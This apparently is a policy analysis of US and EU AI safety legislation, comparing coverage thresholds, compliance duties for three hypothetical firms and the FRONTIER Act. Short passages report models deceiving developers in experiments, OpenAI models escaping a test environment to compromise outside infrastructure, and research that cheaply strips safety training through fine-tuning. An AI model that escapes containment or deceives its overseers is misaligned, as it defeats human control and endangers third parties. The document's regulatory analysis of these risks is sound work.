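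But Ball and Ramakrishnan designed the test to cover few companies. They estimate that five to ten US firms build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. A lower spending threshold could cover Firm A, but a regulator would learn little from it about Firm B, because a few million dollars can pay for a harmless customer-service bot or a capable hacking agent.

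CSIS reports that Michigan's pending House Bill 4668 would cover a model that cost over $5 million in compute if its developer had also spent over $100 million on compute for models in the previous 12 months. Legislators seem to have had in mind DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million, although the experiments behind it cost much more. The second condition exempts a start-up that makes one $6 million model. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, also classifies developers by spending. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, uses several measures, including a valuation over $10 billion, over $1 billion raised for AI and more than 500 AI staff. This makes evasion harder, but it also makes a company's status more complicated to determine, which is a drawback under California's criteria.

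### Measured capability

A capability test measures what a model can do, which is usually what legislators care about. Bommasani and colleagues suggest, for example, measuring how well a model finds software vulnerabilities. They compare such tests to the US limit on lead in children's products, where a laboratory measures the hazard itself, regardless of the manufacturer's size.

Pretraining loss is a poor substitute, as Kaplan's comparison of Claude and OpenAI models showed. According to IT之家, Kaplan recommends running capability benchmarks after all training is complete, alongside other checks, and warns that developers can easily manipulate any single pretraining measure.

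Nobody can measure a model's capability before the model exists. A firm could estimate that capability from earlier versions, but it would know for certain whether a capability-based rule applied to it only after training. That is too late for duties about training data or about protecting the weights during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They give the example of deception, where models have misled their developers in some experiments but experts dispute how far this predicts behaviour in ordinary use.

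Scores also depend on the effort put into the test. A model will score higher with good scaffolding and many attempts, so a firm that wants to avoid the rule can test lazily. An outside tester can catch this, but only with access to the model. If the law instead let each firm decide whether its own scores were high enough to be covered, the result could easily be the same null compliance seen in New York.

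If every developer had to test for every dangerous skill to learn whether the rule covered them, thousands of small, harmless firms would pay for expert work they did not need. A statute can avoid this by requiring a test only when there is a visible reason for one. Firm B, for example, sells an agent that breaks into networks, so it almost certainly measures that skill already to win customers, and reporting the score would cost very little.

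### Modified models

A downstream developer such as Firm B presents a separate problem, because someone else did nearly all of the computing that went into its product. Legislators and regulators have tried to decide how much a firm must change a model before the result counts as the firm's own.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million in compute and also passed a minimum number of operations, according to CSIS. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic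 risk, that threshold is 10^25 operations, so a third is about 3.3 × 10^24.

Suppose Firm B downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and uses 1% of that, or 2 × 10^23, for fine-tuning. The EU would treat Firm B as a provider only if it used more than about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly 33 times as many. Firm B would not meet the $10 million test either, as that sum is two-thirds of its annual revenue. Both rules exclude nearly every small downstream firm, probably on purpose.

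A fixed limit of ten million dollars allows larger modifications each year, because chips improve and the same money buys more computation. The EU's allowance grows with the original model. If one company trained a model with 9 × 10^26 operations, another could add almost 3 × 10^26 without becoming a provider in Europe, although under SB 53 that much training would make it a frontier developer. The dollar rule is easier for a firm to apply in advance, since it knows its own budget but may not know how much compute the original took. A firm could try to avoid either rule by making a series of small changes, unless the law added them together.

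A larger fault is that neither rule depends on what the modification did. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little compute, while a large fine-tuning run may only teach it tax law. New York's legislators tried to cover one worrying method, distillation, in an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which had a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS thinks they probably dropped the tier because developers could find other ways to make small, powerful models that it would not cover.

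A better test for Firm B would be whether a firm has weakened a model's safeguards or trained it for a listed dangerous skill, and then offered the result to others. A firm knows the purpose of its own fine-tuning, so it could tell before starting whether the rule would cover it. Outsiders would find this harder to verify, but they could often infer it from the firm's advertising or by testing the product. The list of skills would have to be short, or the rule would cover thousands of hobbyists who share altered models online.

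### Sector and number of users

Firm C's risks come mostly from the sectors where its agent is used, so a sector-based test suits it best. The firm knows it sells to hospitals and banks, and a regulator can check this from contracts and advertising. Some firms will try to avoid such a rule by claiming their product is not for medical use. Legislators can address this by basing the test on what a firm knows about its customers as well as what it says about its product.

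The main objection to rules based on use is that they are too broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such rules can be at least as burdensome as rules on models, and often much more so, because compliance costs deter customers from using AI at all. A rule for "AI in health care" would cover firms that make appointment reminders as well as firms whose agents adjust medication. A legislature can reduce the problem by naming the functions a rule covers, such as changing a prescription or moving a customer's money without human approval.

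User numbers are a good measure of how much of society depends on a product. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act also lists reach among the factors for designating a model as a systemic risk, and treats 10,000 registered business users as a sign of high impact. Few small firms would reach such numbers. A company learns its user count only after launch, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn it. User numbers are also nearly useless for judging the risk of attacks, since one user with a good hacking agent may be enough to cause serious harm.

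The table compares the seven tests. The last column applies them to Firms A, B and C.

| Test | Known in advance? | Can outsiders check? | Main way around it | Small firms caught | Which of the three firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the plan for the run | Partly, through chip and cloud records | Build on another company's model, or use more compute for answers | Few | A at 10^25; none at 10^26 |
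| Revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes, if the regulator can see the accounts | Live on investors' money | Few, if set high | None at $500 million |
| AI development spending | Mostly, from the budget | Only with access to the accounts | Relabel the work or move it to a partner | Depends on the amount | A, if set low enough |
| Measured capability | Not for certain until after training | Yes, with access to the model | Test lazily | Many, if all must test | B, and perhaps A |
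| Extent of modification (dollar or one-third rule) | Yes for dollars; less surely for a proportion | Rarely | Make many small changes | Very few | None |
| Sector of use | Yes | Mostly | Add a disclaimer | Many, unless narrowly drawn | C |
| Number of users | Only after launch | Not for open weights | Divide one service into several | Few | Probably none |

### The case for keeping rules narrow

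California's legislators considered a wider version of SB 53 before choosing a narrower one. An earlier version let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Another abandoned clause, quoted by CSIS, covered developers with fewer resources or well behind the frontier. If the Attorney General found that these developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to promptly send the legislature a proposal, but it could not extend the law to them itself.

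By September 2025 the bill's supporters had given up both provisions. An analysis that month by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists their other concessions to opponents. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups still opposed the bill, and three others wanted further amendments.

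There are serious arguments for covering only a few firms. A government office that supervises ten companies can learn how each one works. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that governments have few technical experts, and that a wide law would divert them from the most dangerous systems to paperwork from firms that pose little risk. It would also slow down the many ordinary businesses trying to build AI into their products, and its fixed compliance costs would fall hardest on new competitors.

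Narrow laws can also give the government early warning of a danger. New capabilities have usually appeared first at the largest developers, so the government may learn of a danger through rules for those companies before smaller firms can reproduce it. Once legislators knew what to look for, they could extend a specific duty to smaller firms. This is a large part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case. They think the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand uncertain risks, and they doubt that anyone can yet write good rules about particular dangerous properties.

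CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones became law. Even after AI agents carried out high-profile cyberattacks on governments, banks and companies in 2026, the report that Newsom's administration published on 16 November concentrated on major developers. It proposes mandatory safety standards, testing by licensed outside bodies and a state power to halt a model in an emergency, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators can introduce bills on these ideas from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If they pass them, compliance will cost covered firms much more, and small firms will have a stronger reason to resist any lower threshold.

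These are strong arguments against lowering a general threshold. A legislature could still write a narrow rule for small firms with plainly dangerous products, since such a rule might cover only a few dozen companies. Newsom warned in his SB 1047 veto message that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous."

The early-warning argument also depends on quick action after the warning. California's process is slow, and the amendments to SB 53 removed the officials who could have moved faster. If the Department of Technology recommends a new definition in January 2027 and the legislature passes it that year, it would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, based on Ho and colleagues' estimate, a firm could reach the same capability with a sixth of the compute.

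The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 lets the EU respond without waiting for the law to change. The Commission weighs test scores, reach and other factors, and Bommasani and colleagues describe a scientific panel that can alert it to models the threshold misses. A US legislature could adapt the EU's approach for Firm A by presuming that a model above 10^25 is covered unless its developer shows that the model lacks the listed dangerous capabilities. The firm would know its likely status before training and would need only one round of tests to exempt a harmless model.

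Rules for Firms B and C should start from what their products do rather than from compute. A rule for Firm B could apply to anyone who sells an agent built to break into computer systems, with heavier duties if the agent scores above a set level on a standard hacking test. A rule for Firm C could cover agents that make specified decisions in a hospital or bank without human approval. Both definitions depend on facts that the firm knows when it designs the product, and neither would cover a start-up that makes appointment reminders.

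## Deciding what to require, and from whom in the supply chain

AI safety laws and proposals mostly draw on seven duties: registration, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, security for model weights, testing after modification, a published safety plan and an outside audit. The least demanding would take Firm B, which has 60 staff and $15 million in revenue, about a day a year. The most expensive could cost it tens of thousands of dollars a year or more. A legislature also has to decide whether Firm B or the company that trained its model should have each duty, and a duty placed on one of them can change what the other does.

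### Seven duties, from lightest to heaviest

To register, Firm B would tell a public office who it is, which model it started from, how it changed the model and what it sells. The closest published cost estimate is for a much larger task, the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden for companies with very large models or computing clusters. The department expected the companies to spend 5,000 hours a year in total. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides this among the 15 companies the department thought it might cover and gets 333 hours each. At $56.40 an hour, the average wage in a California estimate of compliance costs, that is about $19,000 a year for each company. Trade groups called the department's figure far too low, and the head of one payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. A one-page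 registration should cost much less than any of these.

Incident reporting takes little work in a year without incidents. Firm B would have to keep logs of what its agent does, decide in advance what counts as an incident, and name somebody to file the report. Defining an incident is the difficult part, since California's definition starts at harm on a scale that Firm B may never cause. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. OpenAI told both the public and the European Commission's AI Office. The institute contrasts this with assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. Firm B's product is designed to break into networks, so its threshold for reporting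 should be low. It should have to report if the agent acts outside the network it had permission to attack, or if somebody steals the altered weights.

Whistleblower protection mainly bans firms from punishing staff who report a serious danger, so it costs a firm that wouldn't retaliate anyway almost nothing. Firm B would have to tell employees their rights and give them somewhere to report. An anonymous internal channel has limited use in a firm of 60 people, because colleagues can often guess who wrote the complaint. A contact at a public office would work better and be cheaper for the firm.

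Securing model weights means limiting which employees can copy them, encrypting them, logging access and keeping them off laptops. There are good cost figures for a similar duty, the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. It requires contractors that handle certain sensitive government information to show that they meet federal security standards (SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule* (2024) summarises whom it covers). Petronella Technology Group, a security vendor, quotes the Pentagon's estimates for small firms as $5,977 a year for a basic self-assessment, $37,196 over three years for a fuller one, and $104,670 over three years for certification by an outside assessor. Outside certification would therefore cost Firm B about $35,000 a year, or 0.2% of its revenue. These figures cover only the assessment. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon left out the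 cost of putting the controls in place because contractors should already have paid for them, but an AI start-up may not have done so.

Testing after modification would be a bigger job. Firm B would run the same safety tests on the model before and after fine-tuning, then run the finished agent in a closed test network to check that it stays within its permissions. This might take two engineers several weeks per release, so the duty should apply only to material changes. A firm that starts from open weights has more to do, because most models sold through an API come with some built-in protection, such as input and output filters. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a Columbia University meeting, reports that a lack of standard safety tools also adds to the time and cost.

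A published safety plan would state which dangers the firm tests for, what result would stop a release, and who decides. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the plans of twelve companies, including a few that are far from the largest, such as the coding start-up Magic and the business-software developer Cohere. All twelve plans describe safeguards on released models, but only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Cohere's plan concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. Firm B's plan could be equally selective and run to five pages.

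California's estimate for the risk assessments under its privacy law is a fair guide to the cost of writing such a plan. The estimate is 120 hours, or $6,768, in the first year and 18 to 36 hours in each later year. Rinehart calculates that a firm hiring outside consultants would pay $17,760 for the first year. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours, and two gave figures of 400 to 580. These figures are weak evidence because chatbots have no experience doing the assessments, but official estimates are unreliable too. A 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office, which Rinehart cites, found that one agency had underestimated a paperwork burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

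An outside audit is the heaviest duty, partly because the developer must also keep test records and access logs and have a plan the auditor can compare them with. In the Pentagon scheme, outside certification costs a small firm nearly three times as much as a self-assessment. The gap could be wider for AI safety, where auditors have no settled list of controls to check.

Estimates for complete regimes are higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites figures for the EU's AI Act of up to €400,000 for some types of system, which would be about 3% of Firm B's annual revenue, and up to 17% of a system's total cost. The burden is also uneven. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the EU's data protection law and finds that average costs were modest, such as a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits, but that small firms consistently bore the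 burden while large ones gained market share. The EU has tried to ease the burden on small firms in the AI Act, but as passed in 2024 the Act allowed a simplified quality system only to firms with fewer than 10 employees and under €2 million in turnover (*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025), and Firm B is six times too big to qualify.

### What a downstream firm can do to a model

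The case for giving Firm B any of these duties depends on how much a small firm can change a model's risk. Williams and colleagues collect experiments, mostly from 2023 and 2024, in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from open models while keeping most of their abilities. Limiting users to paid access did not fully prevent tampering either. One team fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API until it acted on harmful instructions, using data that got past the company's checks. Another team found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can also weaken safeguards, so a careful firm could weaken them without knowing.

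Downstream firms can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques for doing this, which measured the gain from each one as the extra training compute needed for the same improvement. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and many were worth more than a twentyfold increase. On the task the technique improves, a fivefold gain would bring Firm A's model, trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, level with one trained with 2 × 10^26, which is twice the US threshold.

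Later research points the same way, with one encouraging exception. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, so a narrow change can have wide effects. The exception came the same year, when Kyle O'Brien and colleagues left text about dangerous biology out of a model's pretraining data. The model then resisted long attempts to teach it the subject by fine-tuning, though it could still use such information if a user supplied it. This matters for the division of duties because only the upstream developer can choose the pretraining data. The models available for alteration have also improved. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model (Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*).

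Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of real harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. This lack of field evidence is a reason to begin with light duties that produce information, such as registration and incident reports.

### Three ways to divide the work

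Williams and colleagues consider three approaches, which a legislature can combine.

A legislature could regulate downstream developers directly. The regulator could then act against risky modifications and would learn who is modifying models and how. But it would have to supervise a large and varied group, some of whom would ignore the rules because they could not afford to comply or did not expect to be caught. If thousands of firms had to write safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use), there might not be enough qualified people to write or check them.

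The law could instead make upstream developers guard against what others do to their models. They could test how easily fine-tuning undoes their safeguards, vet customers before letting them fine-tune, check for prohibited training data, and close offenders' accounts. Several developers already do some of these things, but most of the measures are impractical once the weights are public. Developers that fear punishment for their customers' changes might also ban changes altogether or store customers' conversations. And a company could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent from doing, unless the law covers whoever controls the work.

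The third approach is to rely on negligence law and voluntary guidance. This costs firms the least and can cover dangers that nobody foresaw. But it may do little, because small firms may not follow guidance and injured people rarely know enough about a model to prove that its developer was careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now, and a duty on upstream developers to consider likely modifications whenever a legislature regulates them. For downstream developers, they recommend monitoring for harm before regulating, and they sketch a test for which firms to cover if harm occurs. A firm would be covered only if the original model was already regulated and the firm either knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards or had another reason to think it had created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the upstream developer or much higher scores on dangerous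 tasks. A covered firm would have to register and show either that its changes had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had the risk under control.

This test is sensible except for its first condition, which Williams and colleagues include to keep the rules from spreading to models that would otherwise be exempt. If Firm B starts from a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's, its agent would be covered in Europe and exempt in California. Because so many capable models are now below 10^26 operations, the condition would exempt some of the firms the test is meant to cover. A legislature could drop the condition for any firm whose altered model scores above a set level on a listed dangerous skill.

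Williams and colleagues also look at how regulators treat modified products in other industries:

- **Generic drugs.** The maker of a generic must show that it matches the original, for example in active ingredient, dosage form and strength. In the EU and UK, a company that alters an approved medicine only has to notify the regulator of a minor change but needs approval for a major one.
- **Aircraft.** Anyone who modifies a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers the new part and its effect on the whole plane. A very extensive change may need an entirely new certificate.
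- **Chemicals and food.** EU sellers of chemicals that can be made into explosives must check that buyers have a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. Food businesses must record whom they bought from and whom they sold to, so that officials can trace a contaminated ingredient.

The drug and aircraft rules depend on a regulator having approved the original, and no US regulator approves AI models. The generic-drug test of equivalence also doesn't suit Firm B, whose agent is supposed to be better at hacking than the original model. One part of the aircraft rule does apply, which is that the firm should test the finished agent, including its tools and scaffolding, and not just the fine-tuned model. The chemical and food rules transfer best. At little cost, Firm B can check its customers much as a chemical supplier does, and record which model it altered and who bought the result.

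### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to argue that setting a modest safety standard for the downstream firm, and none for the upstream developer, can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version of their model, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The upstream developer raises it to some level, and the downstream firm then adds to it or leaves it alone. Revenue equals the final safety level, and the two firms split it. Each firm's cost is the square of what it adds, so adding 0.1 costs 0.01 and adding 0.5 costs 0.25.

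With an even revenue split and no regulation, each firm adds 0.25 to safety, because beyond that point extra safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires only the downstream firm to ensure that the product reaches a safety level of 0.49. If the upstream developer invests nothing, the downstream firm has to supply the whole 0.49, which costs it about 0.240. It will do so because its half of the revenue is 0.245. The upstream developer also receives 0.245, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops investing. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and the downstream firm's profit falls almost to zero.

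A somewhat lower standard, such as 0.40, does more damage. The upstream developer still does better by adding nothing, since half of 0.40 is more than 0.1875, and the product's safety level ends up at 0.40. Below 0.375, the upstream developer no longer does better by adding nothing, so both firms act as they would without the rule. Above 0.50, the rule makes the product safer. In this example, a rule on the downstream firm alone backfires only if it sets a standard between 0.375 and 0.50.

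Laufer and colleagues prove that some such standard exists however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also find that standards for both firms can leave everyone better off. If the upstream developer must reach 0.5 and the downstream firm must bring the product to 1.0, each adds 0.5 and keeps 0.25 instead of 0.1875. The firms could not rely on a promise to do this, because once the upstream developer had added its 0.5, the downstream firm would make more money by adding only 0.25, leaving the upstream developer with 0.125. A law that binds both firms solves this problem. Laufer and colleagues found the same two effects when they simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the firms could invest in performance as well as safety.

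The proof is sound, but several of its assumptions fit the AI industry poorly.

In the model, the downstream firm can only add to the safety of what it receives. The model therefore leaves out the danger of downstream firms reducing safety, which Williams and colleagues document.

Backfiring also requires the upstream developer to earn a share of the downstream firm's revenue. Firm B downloads its model for free, so its upstream developer gains nothing by leaving the work to Firm B. Firm A has no upstream developer. Of the three invented firms, only Firm C is in the position the model describes, because it pays for access and its supplier earns more as Firm C sells more.

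Even there, the supplier probably has thousands of other customers, so a new rule for firms that sell to hospitals is unlikely to make it weaken its safeguards for all of them. The risk would be greater if a rule covered most of its customers. In an example with three downstream firms under the same standard, Laufer and colleagues found that safety fell in two of the three markets.

The model also assumes that one firm's safety work is a perfect substitute for the other's. In practice, Firm C cannot retrain its supplier's AI model, and the supplier cannot test how an agent behaves with a hospital's patient files. The less each firm can do the other's safety work, the less the supplier can leave to Firm C. The model further assumes that buyers pay more for safety, so the supplier makes some voluntary effort that it could withdraw. If buyers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one, the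 supplier may be making little voluntary effort in the first place.

Laufer, writing in *Fast Company Middle East* after the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, says that the model does not measure any existing law. It does not show that weak rules usually do harm. The regulator in the model sets its standard once, whereas a legislature may pass a light rule because nothing stronger can pass, and strengthen it later. MichaelDickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, says that light rules may be easier to pass than a strong international agreement, and weighs their benefits against their downsides.

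The model still gives good reason to be wary of rules that make the downstream firm responsible for the product's overall safety and place no duty on the upstream developer. Drafters can avoid this problem by assigning each firm the tasks that only it can do. If the law requires Firm C to test its agent on hospital work and its supplier to test the underlying AI model, neither can meet its own duty by relying on the other.

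### Duties for Firms A, B and C

Firm A should carry almost all of the obligations, because no other company can catch its mistakes. The exception is a regular outside audit, which a firm with $80 million in revenue should need only if its own tests show that the model has a listed dangerous capability.

Firm B's duties should depend on what it changed. If it only trained the model to attack networks, it need not repeat the upstream developer's tests for biological weapons. It should still check that the old safeguards work, because fine-tuning can damage them by accident. Vetting customers matters more for Firm B than for the others, because a criminal who bought its agent could use it without further modification. Firm B could afford an audit every three years at roughly the Pentagon's price for outside certification, but the audit would be justified only if the agent scored above a set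 level on a standard hacking test.

Firm C can usefully test its agent in realistic conditions, limit what the agent can do without a person's approval, and report malfunctions to a public authority and to its supplier, which may be the only company able to fix them. The supplier should have to warn Firm C before changing the model, so that Firm C can test again.

| Duty | Firm A: own model | Firm B: fine-tuned security agent | Firm C: agent for hospitals and banks | Their upstream developers |
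|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Yes | Yes, naming the original model | Only if its agent acts without approval | Yes |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes, including any attack outside the permitted network | Yes, to the authority and the supplier | Yes, and pass warnings to customers |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weight security | Yes, from the start of training | Yes, for the altered weights | None | Yes, unless the weights are public |
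| Testing | For listed dangerous skills, before release | Hacking skill, limits and old safeguards, after each material change | The whole agent, on the customer's tasks | Before release, including how easily others can remove the safeguards |
| Safety plan | Full | Short, on cyberattacks and customer checks | Short, on limits and human approval | Full |
| Outside audit | If tests find a listed dangerous skill | Every three years, above a set test score | None by default | Every year for the largest |

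## Passing a new statute

A statute that places a direct mandate on a company like Firm B needs six parts: a link to one of the legislature's powers, a definition of who must comply, the duties, an agency to supervise them, a power to update the definition, and penalties. The fullest federal example is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It would apply to the companies with the largest models and place no duty on Firms A, B or C, but a drafter who wants to cover those firms can still reuse most of its provisions.

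### How the FRONTIER Act builds a mandate

Congress may act only under powers listed in the Constitution, and to regulate business it usually relies on its power over commerce between the states and with other countries. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995) the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, partly because the statute did not require any connection between the offence and that commerce. Congress later passed the ban again with that requirement added. The FRONTIER Act covers only entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". Any company that sells software to clients in several states meets that test, so the requirement poses no special difficulty for covering small firms. State legislatures have a general power to make laws and do not need a connection to interstate commerce.

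The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including the developer's later fine-tuning. Two higher tiers depend on money, counted over the previous 36 months and across affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
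|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register and pay a fee, hire an outside auditor every year, and report on risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed outside body for continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months |

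A developer has to meet both conditions to enter a higher tier. For the large tier, the spending condition mostly determines who qualifies, because $1 billion over three years is about $333 million a year, while $50 million in revenue over the same period is under $17 million a year, not much more than Firm B earns. The bill would therefore cover most of the heavily funded laboratories with modest sales that are not subject to SB 53's heavier duties, but not a laboratory that has no product on sale.

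The definition also contains a drafting error. It refers to "subsection (l)" for the compute figure, but that section has only numbered paragraphs. A court would probably take (l), the twelfth letter, to mean paragraph 12, which does contain the figure, but a small firm should not need a lawyer to work out whether a law covers it. The bill's power to change the thresholds relies on the same faulty references.

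The lowest tier's duties are light. The developer must publish a report with facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a contact, and may not knowingly misstate them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The bill's definition of an incident suits a firm like Firm B better than California's definition does, because it counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model even if nobody is hurt.

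The bill does not forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, a duty that small firms could easily bear. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Any member of the public could confidentially report a safety incident, but the bill would not stop an employer from dismissing an employee who did. The sponsors' earlier discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, published in June, did forbid retaliation. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes that ban as applying to "AI companies" in general, so it may well have protected staff at Firms A, B and C.

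A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive the reports and license the outside assessors. Fees on large developers would pay for registration. If Congress added several dozen small firms to the register, it would have to raise those fees, charge the small firms or find the money elsewhere.

Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. They apply to every tier, whereas California can fine only large developers under SB 53. At the maximum rate, the penalties for one continuing violation would equal Firm A's annual revenue after 80 days and Firm B's after 15. A court would rarely impose that much, but a legislature that extends duties to smaller firms should scale the maximum to their size. A cap of 3% of annual revenue, for example, would be $450,000 for Firm B.

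The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, would have to sue to collect a penalty. This is prudent because the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud. The same reasoning may apply to other agencies that impose fines themselves.

### Whether Commerce could extend the bill to smaller firms

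Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary may "by regulation increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but may not reduce them. Every two years the Under Secretary must review whether "an increase is warranted". The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the power in the same way. Thresholds that can only rise suit a law meant to follow a few leading companies, but not one aimed at a fixed dangerous ability, which takes less compute to reproduce each year.

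The bill would cover Firm A if it started a training run above 10^26 operations or added more than 6 × 10^25 operations of training to its present model. Firm A would then be in the lowest tier, because it spends far less than $1 billion.

Commerce cannot reach Firm B. The Under Secretary may decide what counts as a substantial modification, but only to determine when a frontier developer must publish a new report. Fine-tuning an open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations would probably not make Firm B a frontier developer, because the developer must itself have trained the model with that much compute.

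Firm C trains no model, so the bill does not cover it. The bill places no requirements on companies using other firms' AI tools, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that they "would carry the lightest requirements".

One provision, on emergency orders, might affect Firm B. If a frontier model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order its developer to stop developing, releasing or using it. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The maximum penalty is $10 million a day, and a person who willfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

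An order also applies to fine-tuned copies of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. Firm B downloaded its copy without dealing with the developer, so it could argue that the order does not bind it even though the order covers its model. A drafter could fix this by also binding anyone who distributes a modified copy after receiving notice.

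To let Commerce cover Firm A, Congress could allow the Under Secretary to raise or lower the compute threshold, but never below 10^25 operations. Congress would also have to change the definition of catastrophic risk. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that include the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, but it defines that risk as one arising from a frontier developer's frontier model. Under this definition, a model below the threshold cannot present catastrophic risk, however dangerous it is. Replacing "frontier model" with "foundation model" and "frontier developer" with "developer" in the definition would remove this circularity.

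The statute would need a separate definition to cover Firm B. Congress could cover any entity that offers, in interstate or foreign commerce, an AI system designed to gain access to other people's computer systems, and require registration, incident reports and tests of the system's limits. Because tests go out of date quickly, Congress could let the Under Secretary choose the standard hacking test and the score that triggers heavier duties. Courts accept this kind of delegation if the statute gives the agency an intelligible principle to follow. The definition for Firm C would name the functions that its agent performs without human approval.

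### AEGIS, the Senate talks and the new Congress

The AEGIS draft, which the investor David Sacks attributed to Anthropic in October 2026, has a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. If Congress enacted this threshold, the statute would cover Firm A without a later rule. Whether Firm A also had the heavier duties would depend on any revenue or spending condition attached to them. Neither threshold would cover Firm B or Firm C.

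The FRONTIER Act's power to raise thresholds is a good answer to Sacks's complaint that the draft would spread to most of Silicon Valley, and it would work just as well if the threshold started at 10^25. Congress could set a low threshold and let Commerce raise it if it covered too many harmless models.

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have taken part in talks on a separate bipartisan bill. In early September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. By the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett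 and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress.

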